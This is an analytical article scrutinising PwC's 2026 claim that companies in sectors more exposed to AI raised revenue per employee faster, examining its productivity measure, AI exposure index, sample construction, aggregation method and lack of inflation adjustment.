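# PwC's 2026 finding that companies more exposed to AI are raising productivity faster

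## What PwC reported in June 2026

PwC, a network of accounting and consulting firms in 136 countries, publishes a yearly study of artificial intelligence and work, the Global AI Jobs Barometer. In the 2026 edition, published on 15 June, PwC reported that companies in the sectors most exposed to AI had raised their revenue per employee by 33.5% since 2018, compared with 24.0% for companies in the least exposed sectors. "Exposed" here refers to how far AI could in principle do or assist the work in a sector, whether or not anyone there uses it.

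Studies of individual workers often show AI speeding up particular tasks, but economists have had trouble finding the effect in national statistics, as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, noted in *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026). Company accounts cover more than a single task but less than the whole economy, so a clear difference between companies more and less exposed to AI would be useful evidence on this open question.

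Most of the Barometer, though, is based on job advertisements rather than company accounts. In its press release, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), PwC reported using more than one billion ads from 27 countries and territories. About two-fifths of them (449 million) came from the United States, and 122 million came from Britain. PwC used the ads to study which skills employers ask for, what pay they offer and which jobs they are trying to fill.

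For the productivity finding, PwC took the accounts of about 52,000 companies from Orbis, a commercial database, and divided revenue by headcount, as it explains in the methods appendix to its slide deck, *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026). The exposure scores come from descriptions of occupations and British employment figures. PwC used the billion ads for neither, so they don't support the 33.5% figure. A reader of the press release could easily think they do, because PwC mentions the ads near the top and the company financial data only in a note at the end.

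PwC's preferred summary is that productivity growth is "40% higher" at the most exposed companies. Growth of 33.5% is indeed 40% higher than growth of 24.0%, but the gap in productivity itself is not 40%. If two companies each took in $100,000 per employee in 2018 and grew by those percentages by 2025, they would then take in $133,500 and $124,000 per employee, putting the exposed company a little under 8% ahead. PwC adds that the exposed group's lead in growth has tripled since 2022, "when AI adoption soared", from 3.1 percentage points to 9.5.

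PwC described the connection between AI and productivity more strongly in some places than in others. In the slide deck, AI is "strongly linked" to productivity gains. On the study's web page, *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026), it "links directly" to them, and in the press release AI "is driving a productivity boom". The calculation compares growth in two groups of sectors, which can establish a link but can't by itself show that AI caused the gains.

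PwC made several other claims in the full report, *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026):

- Headcount and pay have both grown faster at the most exposed companies than at the least exposed.
- A small set of "superstar" companies, the fifth of the most exposed group whose revenue per employee grew fastest, averaged growth of 163%. (The number travelled badly. In a news story the same day, Mousicos (2026), in *Companies Most Exposed to AI See 163% Growth in Productivity*, gave it to the exposed companies as a whole.)
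- The labour market is splitting between jobs that AI "professionalises" and jobs that it "democratises".

PwC calls a job professionalised when AI takes over the simpler tasks and leaves people the expert ones. Its example is the recruiter, who no longer has to screen CVs but still negotiates contracts. In a democratised job, AI takes over the expert tasks. For example, software manages the inventory while the inventory clerk moves the stock. PwC classes 22% of advertised jobs as professionalised, 52% as democratised and the rest as barely exposed to AI. Between 2018 and 2025, ads for professionalised jobs grew 39%, against 17% for democratised jobs. Since 2021, advertised salaries have risen 37% for professionalised jobs and 26% for democratised ones. These findings may be right, but they can't confirm the productivity result, because job ads don't show how much a company produces.

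### Revenue per employee and labour productivity

Labour productivity is output per unit of labour. The OECD measures it as gross domestic product (GDP) per hour worked for a whole country, and as value added per hour for an industry, as in *Productivity patterns across industries*. Value added is the value of what a business produces minus the value of the goods and services it bought to produce it, and GDP is roughly the sum of value added across an economy, as the OECD explains in *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels*. Statisticians also adjust for inflation so that higher prices alone don't raise the figure.

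PwC measures productivity as revenue per employee, which is simpler than the value added per hour that an official statistician would want. For example, an architecture practice with ten employees, each working 1,500 hours a year, might charge clients $2 million and spend $500,000 on software, rent and outside surveyors. Its revenue per employee would be $200,000. Its value added would be $1.5 million, or $100 for each of the 15,000 hours worked.

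If the ten architects design more buildings in the same hours, both numbers go up. But revenue per employee can also go up without anyone becoming more productive.

Price changes are the obvious reason revenue per employee and value added per hour can move differently. If the practice raises its fees by 10%, its own costs also rise by 10%, and it designs as many buildings as before, revenue per employee rises to $220,000. Value added per hour, after adjusting for the price rises, is still $100.

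Outsourcing is less obvious and can matter more. Suppose two of the ten employees produce technical drawings, and the practice decides to buy the drawings from an outside firm for $300,000 a year instead. Clients still pay $2 million, but the practice now has eight employees, so revenue per employee rises by a quarter, to $250,000. Value added falls to $1.2 million because the practice buys more from outside, and hours fall to 12,000, so value added per hour stays at $100.

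Economists have long known about this problem. Cobbold's 2003 staff paper for Australia's Productivity Commission, *A Comparison of Gross Output and Value-Added Methods of Productivity Estimation*, explains that outsourcing cuts a business's labour while leaving its total output much the same, so economists generally prefer to measure labour productivity by value added. Cobbold cites Dutch figures for the metal industry in the late 1980s, when labour productivity grew 1.5% a year measured by value added and 3.25% a year measured by gross output, which includes the value of purchased inputs. In other industries and periods, labour productivity grew faster when measured by value added, so there is no standard correction. The OECD's manual *Measuring Productivity* (2001) treats the choice of measure as especially relevant for industries and individual firms, the level PwC studies.

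Headcount is a smaller problem, because it counts part-time and full-time employees the same. If everyone at the practice worked 10% longer and designed 10% more, revenue per employee would rise by 10% but output per hour would stay the same.

PwC's measure can also understate productivity gains from AI. If AI lets the practice produce twice as many designs, but every competitor has the same tools and the going fee falls by half, revenue per employee stays at $200,000 even though real output per worker has doubled.

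PwC describes no adjustment for inflation in its methods. If prices had risen equally in both groups, removing inflation would lower both growth figures but leave the exposed companies ahead by the same proportion, a little under 8%. The "40% higher" figure would change, however. With a price rise of 20% in both groups (a round number for illustration), growth of 33.5% and 24.0% becomes 11.3% and 3.3%, so the exposed companies' growth would be more than three times as high. A ratio that depends this much on the treatment of inflation is a poor way to express the result. Prices probably did not rise equally, since PwC's least exposed group includes mining, where revenue follows commodity prices.

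In PwC's defence, revenue and headcount are the figures most often found in company accounts. Calculating value added from accounts usually requires staff costs, and about a quarter of the companies in PwC's productivity sample had no usable figure for them. PwC is also open about the measure in the full report, calling it "topline productivity growth (measured in revenue per employee)". In the press release, however, it describes the superstars' figure as "labour productivity gains" without that explanation.

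Even a perfect measure of labour productivity would not isolate what workers contribute. According to the OECD's note on *GDP per hour worked*, the figure only partly reflects people's abilities or effort, since it also depends on equipment, purchased inputs, organisation and scale. A company that buys better machines will show higher labour productivity even if the same staff work no harder.

### Exposure and use

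PwC gave each company in the sample the exposure score of its sector and did not ask whether the company uses AI. It gives architecture and insurance as examples of high exposure, and mining and waste treatment as examples of low exposure. An architecture practice therefore counts as highly exposed even if its owner has banned AI from the office, while a waste company that sorts rubbish with AI-guided robots counts as barely exposed.

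This approach is practical because nearly every company in a database like Orbis has an industry code, while finding out about AI use takes a survey. The OECD points out that even within one country, surveys give different estimates of adoption, partly because they define AI differently. Still, the studies it reviews on AI's effect on productivity so far mostly start from measures of adoption, while PwC starts from the potential for AI use.

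PwC's appendix defines a high score as meaning that a larger share of a sector's work is in occupations "where AI capabilities are relevant". PwC is less careful in the press release, though its first description of the two groups, as companies "most able to use AI" and "least able to use AI", is arguably still a statement about potential. A few paragraphs later it writes of companies that "continue to boost productivity with AI", and Joe Atkinson, its global chief AI officer, describes how the companies with the greatest returns on AI are using it. The Orbis figures can't show whether or how a company uses AI, because PwC took only revenue, headcount and staff costs from them. The full report's account of what the superstars do differently comes from a separate PwC study of AI performance.

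### PwC's interest in the result

PwC sells AI services that include assessing whether a company is ready for AI, training staff, helping to choose models, and building and running the systems (*Artificial intelligence services*). It also sells agent OS (*The AI agent platform for enterprises*), which companies use to connect and supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. PwC advertises that automating entire workflows this way can cut manual effort by up to 95%.

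The Barometer's recommendations closely resemble this catalogue. PwC gives business leaders five next steps, including "Invest in agentic AI, the ultimate complement to human expertise." The list links to PwC's own pages on AI agents and AI performance. The study's web page ends with contact details for Atkinson and for Peter Brown, who leads PwC's workforce advisory practice, and the full report names both among its sponsors. PwC supports the advice about agents with its AI performance study, in which the companies getting the most value from AI were twice as likely to deploy agents as those seeing lower returns. The company accounts cannot support that advice because they don't show which companies have agents.

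PwC's annual review, *Transform Today, Build Tomorrow* (2026), reports revenue of $60.2 billion for the year to June 2026. Advisory work brought in $25.8 billion of that, but neither figure is a measure of AI revenue, and advisory also includes deals, strategy and risk. PwC's firms invested $3 billion over the year, with a focus on AI and technology. In the same review, Mohamed Kande, the global chairman, cites the Barometer's finding on professionalised jobs as a reason for PwC's spending on its own staff. PwC also belongs to a sector it describes as highly exposed to AI. The professional services edition of the *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) ranks that sector third on its exposure index, behind financial services and the technology, media and telecoms group.

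A firm like PwC does better business when executives believe that companies more exposed to AI are pulling ahead, which is a good reason to check its calculation but not evidence that the calculation is wrong. PwC has made its work easier to check than marketing material usually is. In a separate methods document for *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026), it gives the formula for each measure, explains how a company gets its exposure score, and lists every filter it applied to the Orbis data and how many companies each one removed. It also acknowledges in a note under the headcount chart that companies that left the market during the period are missing from the sample, "creating a survivorship bias".

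## How PwC scores a company's exposure to AI

PwC builds each sector's exposure score from scores for the occupations in it, using a method from academic research. In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) scored 774 American occupations and put the results online for other researchers to use.

An occupation's exposure score is meant to measure how closely the abilities needed for the work relate to what AI systems do. The score doesn't distinguish between AI replacing people in that occupation and AI helping them, so a high score doesn't predict job losses or higher output.

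### Scoring an occupation

PwC builds its scores on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of American jobs. For each occupation, O*NET rates 52 abilities, from deductive reasoning to finger dexterity. Each ability has a rating from 1 to 5 for its importance to the job and a rating of up to 7 for the level the job requires. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 and a level of 4.88, while static strength has the minimum on both scales.

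To link these abilities to AI, Felten and colleagues chose ten applications of AI whose progress the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, had been tracking: strategy games such as chess, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and the recognition of instrumental music. They then asked gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk service how related each application is to each ability. The answers gave each of the 520 pairings of an application with an ability a score between 0 and 1.

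An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten numbers:

$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the relatedness of application $i$ to ability $j$. An ability with a relatedness of 0.5 to every application has an exposure of 5, and the highest possible exposure is 10. All ten applications count equally, so video games count as much as language modelling, which looks odd in 2026. However, Felten and colleagues got largely consistent scores when they tried other sets of applications, because all the applications related most strongly to cognitive and sensory abilities.

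The score for an occupation $k$ is a weighted average of the 52 ability exposures:

$$\text{AIOE}_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}$$

AIOE stands for AI Occupational Exposure. $L_{jk}$ is the level of ability $j$ that the occupation requires, and $I_{jk}$ is the ability's importance. Each is divided by the maximum of its scale so that the two count equally. For chief executives, oral comprehension has a weight of 4.88/7 × 4.5/5, or about 0.63, and static strength has a weight of zero.

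A made-up occupation with only two abilities shows how the average works. Reading has an exposure of 8, and lifting has an exposure of 2. If reading has a weight of 0.6 and lifting has a weight of 0.2, the occupation's score is (8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 6.5. If the weights are swapped, the score falls to 3.5.

Dividing by the total weight lowers the ranking of jobs that need many abilities. Before this step, surgeons ranked third among all occupations in exposure, largely because surgery requires so many abilities, both physical and mental. Afterward they ranked 387th, about the middle of the list. Physicists, who use fewer, mostly mental abilities, fell only from fourth to 61st.

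PwC illustrates its own version with lawyers, whose most important abilities are oral expression, written comprehension and deductive reasoning. Lawyers have a raw score of 6.85, which means their abilities have an average relatedness of about 0.69 to the ten applications, if PwC's raters used the same 0-to-1 scale as the original survey. PwC then rescales the occupations' scores to run from 0 to 1, which puts lawyers at 0.974.

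The 0.974 is lawyers' exposure relative to other occupations, not the share of their work that AI can do. PwC doesn't give its rescaling formula, but the usual one sets the lowest-scoring occupation to 0 and the highest to 1. If PwC used that formula, lawyers score almost as high as the most exposed occupation. Felten and colleagues rescaled their scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so many occupations have negative scores. The order of the occupations is the same either way, and PwC needs only the order to sort companies into quarters.

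### What PwC changed

PwC's *The Fearless Future* (2025) used the industry scores that Felten and colleagues had published. PwC rebuilt them for the 2026 edition, arguing that the originals reflect the world of 2018–19 and that AI can now do a much wider range of cognitive and creative work.

The O*NET data was overdue for an update. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), which builds a similar index for robots, reports that 92 of the 774 occupation codes in the original scores are out of date. But the update probably didn't change the ranking of occupations much. *Follow the money* (2024) had already recalculated the index with O*NET's 2024 ability ratings, which it describes as slightly different from the earlier ones. Felten and colleagues also found that revisions to O*NET changed their scores little over short and medium periods.

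The new matrix could matter more. PwC replaced the gig workers' ratings with ratings from specialists in its own data and AI team. Updating the ratings makes sense, since someone rating "language modelling" before 2021 had a far weaker technology in mind. It is less clear that specialists rate better than gig workers, because Felten and colleagues found that their matrix stayed consistent when they kept only the respondents with graduate degrees, or only those with degrees in computer science or engineering.

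The new ratings are also harder to check. Felten and colleagues published their whole matrix, while PwC's methods document gives neither the matrix nor the number of people who filled it in, and doesn't say how far they agreed. PwC may also have asked them a different question. The original survey was about how *related* an application is to an ability, but PwC describes assessing "the capability of 10 AI applications to conduct" the abilities, which is a stronger idea. (Elsewhere in the same document PwC, too, writes of how AI systems "relate" to abilities.)

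PwC sells AI services, so its staff could have an interest in making AI look widely applicable, but this probably matters less than it seems because PwC ranks companies against one another. If its staff had rated every ability somewhat too high, the ranking would hardly change. To affect the productivity result, they would have had to overrate the particular abilities that fast-growing sectors use.

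### From occupations to companies

Felten and colleagues scored each American industry by averaging the scores of its occupations, weighted by how many people worked in each occupation in 2019. PwC did the same kind of calculation with British employment data and Britain's industry classification, SIC07.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of insurance workers are underwriters and claims handlers with a score of 0.9, 30% are sales staff with a score of 0.7, and 10% are caretakers and other manual staff with a score of 0.2. The sector's score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.77. If mining has 20% office staff at 0.9 and 80% machine operators at 0.2, its score is 0.34. PwC's description of the calculation is not entirely clear. PwC calls the scores "employment-weighted" but also says that they come from the share of employment in "AI-exposed occupations", which could mean that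 it counts only the occupations above some cut-off.

PwC combines ability ratings for American jobs with British staffing data to score companies from every country in the study, according to its *Energy, Utilities and Resources Analysis* (2026), one of its sector reports. If insurers in India employ more travelling agents and fewer underwriters than insurers in Britain, their exposure scores won't reflect the difference.

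Finally, PwC gives each company the score for its industry code in Orbis. Those codes follow NAICS, the North American classification, which doesn't fully match the British one. PwC dropped 41,096 companies, 29% of those with a usable code, because their four-digit code had no direct match in its index. It doesn't report which industries they were in. Dropping them does little harm if they were spread evenly across industries, but it could have changed the growth figure for either group if they were mostly in a few.

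Alder and Birch are two imaginary insurers. In 2018 each has 1,000 employees and revenue of $400 million. Alder then builds AI into most of its work, using it to read claims, draft letters to customers and flag possible fraud. Birch bans AI. By 2025 both still have 1,000 employees, but Alder's revenue has reached $600 million and Birch's $440 million.

Both companies have the same industry code, so they get the same score and both count as "most exposed". PwC divides the whole group's total revenue by its total headcount. For these two companies combined, revenue per employee grows 30%, from $400,000 to $520,000.

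Now suppose that Birch used AI, while Alder banned it and grew by charging higher premiums. PwC's calculation still gives 30%, because it doesn't depend on whether either insurer used AI. Distinguishing the two cases requires data on which companies use AI.

Felten and colleagues suggest scoring companies more finely, using each company's own mix of occupations. This would distinguish an insurer that employs mostly underwriters from one that employs mostly travelling agents. But it requires a breakdown of each company's staff, which PwC didn't have, and it would still give Alder and Birch the same score if they had the same mix of occupations.

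### Which companies count as most exposed

The "most exposed companies" are those in sectors with a lot of office and professional work. The top four industries in the 2021 ranking are securities and other investments, accounting, insurance funds and legal services. The lowest-scoring industries include support services for growing crops, building contractors, slaughterhouses, warehousing and waste collection. Among occupations, genetic counsellors have the highest score and dancers the lowest.

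Mental abilities account for most of these differences. Felten and colleagues compare surgeons with meat slaughterers, who also need steady and skilful hands. Surgeons are at the 52nd percentile of exposure and slaughterers are at the 2nd, because surgeons also do a great deal of reasoning. The other abilities a job requires also affect its exposure. Accountants and mathematical technicians rely on mental abilities to the same degree, but accountants are at the 99th percentile and the technicians are at the 68th. Nearly all the other abilities an accountant uses are sensory, such as speech perception, and these relate to AI more closely than physical abilities do.

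PwC's new scores seem to give similar results. PwC's *Financial Services and Private Equity & Principal Investors* (2026) reports that financial services ranks first of its eight broad sectors. Next come technology, media and telecoms; professional services; government; health; manufacturing; consumer markets; and energy, utilities and resources. City AM's *Britain's most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill* reports that a 2026 British government assessment reached a similar view. It found AI most applicable to data processing, analysis and routine mental work, which are concentrated in finance, professional services and information industries.

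The productivity result depends on a finer division than these eight sectors, and PwC hasn't published it. Under the productivity chart in its slide deck, PwC refers readers to an appendix for the "full list of sectors" in the top and bottom quarters, but neither the appendix nor the separate methods document contains the list. PwC reprints the chart in the full report without mentioning a list. In the energy report, PwC describes the index data as "available upon request".

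PwC gives only four examples: insurance and architecture in the top quarter, and mining and waste treatment in the bottom quarter. The 2021 ranking, which put software publishers ninth from the top, gives some idea of where the rest fall, but the new ratings may have moved industries into or out of those quarters. Readers therefore can't tell from what PwC has published whether a few industries account for most of the difference between 33.5% and 24.0%.

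Physical work scores low partly because Felten and colleagues tried to separate AI from robotics, machine vision and self-driving vehicles. A mine's driverless trucks, for example, don't raise its sector's score.

Like PwC's press release, three other descriptions of the result blur exposure to AI with use of it. *AI Jobs Barometer 2026* (2026), on PwC Belgium's website, explains "AI-exposed companies" as companies where AI affects the way of working. *A New Divide*, an article in the trade magazine EME Outlook, presents the growth figures as a gap between organisations that have successfully embedded AI in their operations and those that haven't. PwC's financial services report attributes that sector's growth to "AI adoption", although its evidence is the sector's exposure score and revenue per employee.

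### How well exposure predicts AI use

These descriptions would be roughly right if companies in exposed sectors were reliably the ones using AI. There is some evidence of a connection. Felten and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between an occupation's exposure and how often its job ads ask for AI skills. PwC's figures allow a similar check by sector:

| Sector | Exposure rank (of eight) | Share of job ads asking for AI skills, 2025 |
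|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 1 | 5.4% |
| Technology, media and telecoms | 2 | 11.4% |
| Professional services | 3 | 5.6% |
| Health | 5 | 0.9% |
| Energy, utilities and resources | 8 | 2.4% |

The three most exposed sectors advertise for AI skills more than the other two in the table, but within each group the order doesn't match the exposure ranking. Technology companies ask for AI skills twice as often as financial companies, which rank above them on exposure. Energy is the least exposed sector, yet its companies ask for AI skills more than twice as often as those in health. Job ads are also an imperfect sign of use, since a hospital can buy an AI tool for reading scans without hiring anybody who knows how to build one.

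Records of what people do with AI are better evidence. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) compared exposure scores with data from the AI company Anthropic on the work people do with its model, Claude. For each of 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task, they had seven AI models judge whether a current AI system could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. The combined scores were better than the most widely used earlier index, from 2023, at ranking tasks people use Claude for above tasks they don't. Part of the improvement came from having more finely graded scores.

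So exposure carries some information about use. But only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to Anthropic's data had any recorded use. Many of the rest may be tasks AI can't help with. In other cases, people may be slow to adopt AI or use a different product, like lawyers who use specialised legal services. Anthropic's data also leave out any task with fewer than 100 observations.

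They also point out that Anthropic's measure automatically counts a task as unused if the 2023 index rated it as unexposed, even if people do use Claude for it. This builds some agreement between exposure and use into the data, which further weakens the comparison.

Mouchel and colleagues also didn't test PwC's index. They scored tasks, while PwC scores abilities and averages them over whole sectors. A sector average might predict use better than task scores do, because errors about individual tasks partly cancel out, or worse, because it ignores every difference between companies in the same sector. The natural test would compare PwC's sector scores with official surveys of whether businesses use AI, but PwC doesn't report such a comparison.

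Exposure indices do not always agree. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares six of them. The one from Felten and colleagues gives the highest scores to investigative and enterprising jobs, which involve a lot of analysis and communication. An index that Webb built in 2020 from the text of patents also gives high scores to investigative jobs, but it does the same for physical ones. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, concludes that scores vary widely with the method, though it finds that recent indices mostly give higher scores to jobs with more "brain work", as PwC's does.

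Smaller choices can also matter. Mouchel and colleagues had to decide how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with extra software that doesn't exist yet. They counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index did when they gave such tasks half credit, but more when they gave them none. They argue that data can't settle this choice and that anyone publishing an index should report the results under the alternatives. Other researchers deal with the problem by using several indices. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of AI and hiring, uses three, each with its own assumptions about what AI can do, while PwC reports its productivity result for one.

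### Why exposure is still worth using

PwC can score a company's exposure without asking its executives whether the company uses AI. This is an advantage because executives may exaggerate, may not know which tools their staff use, and may disagree about what counts as AI.

A more important advantage of the exposure score is that a company can't raise it after a good year, because the score comes from the company's industry code. Using AI, by contrast, is a choice that may depend on how well a company is already doing. A company that has had a good year has more money to spend on AI, and a well-run company may both adopt AI early and grow quickly for other reasons. In either case, companies that use AI would look more productive than companies that don't, even if AI had no effect.

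Medical researchers use similar reasoning when they compare all the patients they offered a drug with all the patients they didn't, whether or not the patients took it. Patients who take their pills often differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the takers with everyone else would be misleading. However, patients who skip their pills dilute the measured effect. Companies like Birch that ignore AI would likewise dilute any effect of AI on the exposed group, so PwC's gap could understate what AI does for the companies that use it.

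Researchers running a drug trial decide at random who gets the drug, but companies don't end up in insurance or mining at random, and the two industries differ in far more than their exposure to AI.

PwC's revision of the index also slightly weakens the argument. Felten and colleagues published their scores in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before most of the gap in PwC's figures opened, so the gap can't have influenced them. PwC's staff made the new ratings after much of the growth had already happened. They rated abilities rather than industries, so it would have been hard to steer the result even on purpose, but PwC could easily remove the doubt by publishing the 2018–2025 comparison using both the 2021 scores and the new ones.

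## What the company accounts show

PwC started with 144,524 companies in Orbis, all with revenue of at least $50 million, and kept 52,274 of them, or 36%. Its methods document gives the reason for each removal:

| Reason for removal | Companies removed | Companies left |
|---|---|---|
| No usable four-digit industry code | 1,893 | 142,631 |
| Industry code with no matching exposure score | 41,096 | 101,535 |
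| Revenue or headcount missing for 2018 or for 2024/25 | 47,780 | 53,755 |
| Fewer than 10 employees | 1,447 | 52,308 |
| Zero or negative revenue | 34 | 52,274 |

Missing figures removed the most companies from the sample. Of those with an exposure score, almost half (47%) lacked revenue or headcount for at least one end of the period. Often the reason is mainly legal, since most private American companies don't have to publish accounts, while large British ones do. The sample also leaves out companies founded after 2018, including AI developers such as Anthropic, which started in 2021, because they have no figures for 2018.

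PwC required companies to have at least $50 million in revenue and ten employees, and 1,447 companies failed the employee minimum. A company with nine employees and $50 million in revenue takes in more than $5 million per employee. Many of the companies that failed are probably holding companies or trading offices whose real workforce is employed elsewhere in the same group. Orbis holds accounts for both parent companies and their subsidiaries, and PwC doesn't explain how it avoided counting the same revenue and staff twice.

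The companies that remain are mostly large and established. Kalemli-Özcan, Sørensen and colleagues (2024), in *How to Construct Nationally Representative Firm-Level Data from the Orbis Global Database*, found that small and medium-sized companies account for a large share of economic activity, and PwC's revenue threshold excludes most of them. So we can't infer much from the result about a dental surgery or a ten-person architecture practice, even though PwC gives architecture as an example of a highly exposed sector.

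Orbis is a reasonable choice for studying large companies. *Coverage and representativeness of Orbis data*, an OECD working paper, compares the database with official statistics and concludes that it works better for global studies than for comparisons between countries. The paper also finds that it works better for top performers and multinationals than for struggling companies, and better for average performance or changes within companies than for tracking which companies enter and leave a market. PwC's study is global and follows large companies over time, so Orbis mostly suits it. However, the database's weakness in tracking companies that leave the market does affect PwC's result.

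### Pooled totals or average growth rates

For each group of companies, PwC's methods document describes adding up all the revenue and dividing it by all the employees:

$$P_t=\frac{\sum_i R_{i,t}}{\sum_i N_{i,t}}$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the revenue of company $i$ in year $t$, and $N_{i,t}$ is its headcount. The group's growth since 2018 is $P_t/P_{2018}-1$.

Under this formula, the largest companies mostly determine the group's growth. Suppose ten companies each take in $200,000 per employee. One employs 91,000 people, and the other nine employ 1,000 each. If the largest company raises its revenue per employee by 50% and the other nine don't change, the group's revenue per employee rises by 45.5%, while the average of the ten companies' growth rates is only 5%.

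A few dozen giants could produce most of the difference between the two groups if they hold much of the revenue and staff, even though each quarter of PwC's sample has about 13,000 companies. PwC gives no margin of error and doesn't report the gap without the biggest companies. That check would be useful because Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues found that the share of an industry's activity held by its top companies changes with the sample a researcher uses.

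A pooled figure can also rise when no single company's figure does. Suppose a reinsurer has revenue of $1 million per employee, an accounting firm has $200,000 per employee, and each employs 1,000 people. Their combined revenue is $600,000 per employee. If the reinsurer doubles both its revenue and its staff, the combined figure rises 22%, to about $733,000, though neither company's own figure has changed. Economists do count a shift of workers to more productive companies as productivity growth, but here the 22% would mean very little, since the reinsurer's figure is high mainly because a small staff handles large premiums.

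PwC may not have used the pooled formula for the figures it published. It titles the chart "Average firm growth rate in productivity", which sounds like an average of the companies' own growth rates. One step in the methods document also fits an average better. Before calculating the results, PwC reset any company's productivity growth below the 1st percentile or above the 99th to the value at that percentile, which would have affected roughly 500 companies at each end. This capping affects an average of growth rates but not total revenue divided by total headcount, which doesn't use the companies' growth rates.

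Both methods have drawbacks. An average of growth rates gives a small company as much weight as a giant, and it is biased upward. If one company's revenue per employee doubles from $100,000 to $200,000 and another's halves from $200,000 to $100,000, the average growth rate is +25%, even though their combined revenue per employee is unchanged if the companies are the same size. The bias is larger in a group whose companies' growth rates vary more. A pooled total doesn't have this problem, but the cap doesn't protect it from data errors, such as a large insurer's headcount entered with two zeros missing.

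PwC probably used the pooled formula, because it sets that formula out in words for productivity and pay and describes the equivalent sum for headcount. All three charts are titled "average firm growth rate", but that may just be loose wording. The cap may have been for the superstar figures, which involve sorting companies by their own growth rates. PwC could remove the doubt by publishing the result both ways.

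### The figures year by year

PwC gives the growth in revenue per employee since 2018 for four years. The last two columns of this table are calculated from PwC's figures:

| Year | Least exposed | Most exposed | Gap in percentage points | Relative lead of the most exposed since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 18.7% | 21.8% | 3.1 | 2.6% |
| 2023 | 20.4% | 23.7% | 3.3 | 2.7% |
| 2024 | 22.9% | 28.8% | 5.9 | 4.8% |
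| 2025 | 24.0% | 33.5% | 9.5 | 7.7% |

The last column is one group's level divided by the other's, with both set to 100 in 2018. The 7.7% for 2025 and PwC's "40% higher" are two measures of the same result, but PwC's figure compares growth rates instead of levels. Neither number shows which group takes in more per employee, because PwC doesn't publish the dollar amounts.

Over seven years, productivity grew by the equivalent of 4.2% a year at the most exposed companies and 3.1% at the least exposed. A gap of about one percentage point a year is substantial for productivity and would add up to a lot over a few decades, but it sounds much more modest than "40% higher".

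The timing is more surprising. PwC writes in the full report that the most exposed companies have "leapt ahead" since 2022, when AI use soared. They did pull further ahead of the least exposed companies, but their own growth slowed:

| Period | Least exposed, growth per year | Most exposed, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 2022–2025 | 1.5% | 3.1% |

Growth fell by about two percentage points a year in the most exposed group and by almost three in the least exposed, so the gap between them widened. In PwC's chart, the most exposed group's figures alone show no sign that a powerful new technology arrived in 2022.

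In 2023, productivity grew at nearly the same rate in both groups, 1.6% for the most exposed companies and 1.4% for the least exposed. The most exposed grew 4.1% in 2024 and the least exposed 2.1%, and in 2025 the figures were 3.6% and 0.9%. Almost all of the widening between the groups after 2022 therefore came in 2024 and 2025. The pickup among the most exposed companies after 2023 fits the idea that companies needed a year or so to put new AI tools to work, but their growth stayed below its 2018–2022 average in all three years.

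About a third of the 2025 gap, 3.1 points out of 9.5, already existed in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. PwC's chart has no figures for 2019, 2020 or 2021, so it can't show whether the gap grew steadily until 2022 or opened and partly closed during the pandemic. If the gap varied by several points between 2018 and 2022, the 6.4-point increase over the next three years would look less remarkable.

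PwC also doesn't say how it treated companies with no figures for 2022 or 2023. Its filters require revenue and headcount only for 2018 and for 2024 or 2025. If it dropped companies from the years where they had no figures, the bars in the chart would cover slightly different sets of companies, and some of the change from year to year would come from that difference.

### Inflation

PwC apparently didn't adjust any of these figures for inflation. The US consumer price index rose 28.2% over the period, from an average of 251.1 in 2018 to 321.9 in 2025, according to the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026), which reproduces figures from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics.

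That is more than the 24.0% growth PwC found at the least exposed companies, and not much less than the 33.5% it found at the most exposed. Dividing PwC's figures by the US index gives a rough idea of growth after inflation:

| Year | Rise in US consumer prices since 2018 | Least exposed, adjusted | Most exposed, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16.5% | +1.8% | +4.5% |
| 2023 | 21.3% | −0.8% | +1.9% |
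| 2024 | 24.9% | −1.6% | +3.1% |
| 2025 | 28.2% | −3.3% | +4.1% |

On this rough measure, revenue per employee at the most exposed companies was only 4.1% higher in 2025 than in 2018, and slightly lower than in 2022. At the least exposed companies it fell. These numbers show little sign of the "productivity boom" in PwC's press release. The "40% higher" comparison also no longer makes sense, because one of the growth rates is negative.

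The relative lead is still 7.7%, however, because general inflation lowers both groups' figures by the same proportion. (The gap in percentage points does shrink a little, from 9.5 to 7.4.)

The American index is a crude choice for a worldwide sample, but euro area prices rose by a similar amount in the later years. Annual rates in FocusEconomics' *Inflation in Euro Area* imply that consumer prices there rose about 10.3% between 2022 and 2025, against 10.0% in the United States. Revenue per employee at the most exposed companies rose 9.6% over the same three years, slightly less than prices in either place. Prices rose faster in many other places. *World and Regional Inflation*, an International Monetary Fund data brief by Nygaard and Vu (2025), puts global inflation at 9.6% at its peak in September 2022 and 3.6% in September 2025, when inflation in advanced economies was around 2.5%.

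A bigger objection to the adjusted table is that it uses consumer prices instead of the prices of what each company sells. To measure real output, a statistician would adjust an insurer's revenue for the price of insurance and a mining company's revenue for the price of ore. If those prices moved differently, using them would change the gap as well as the growth rates.

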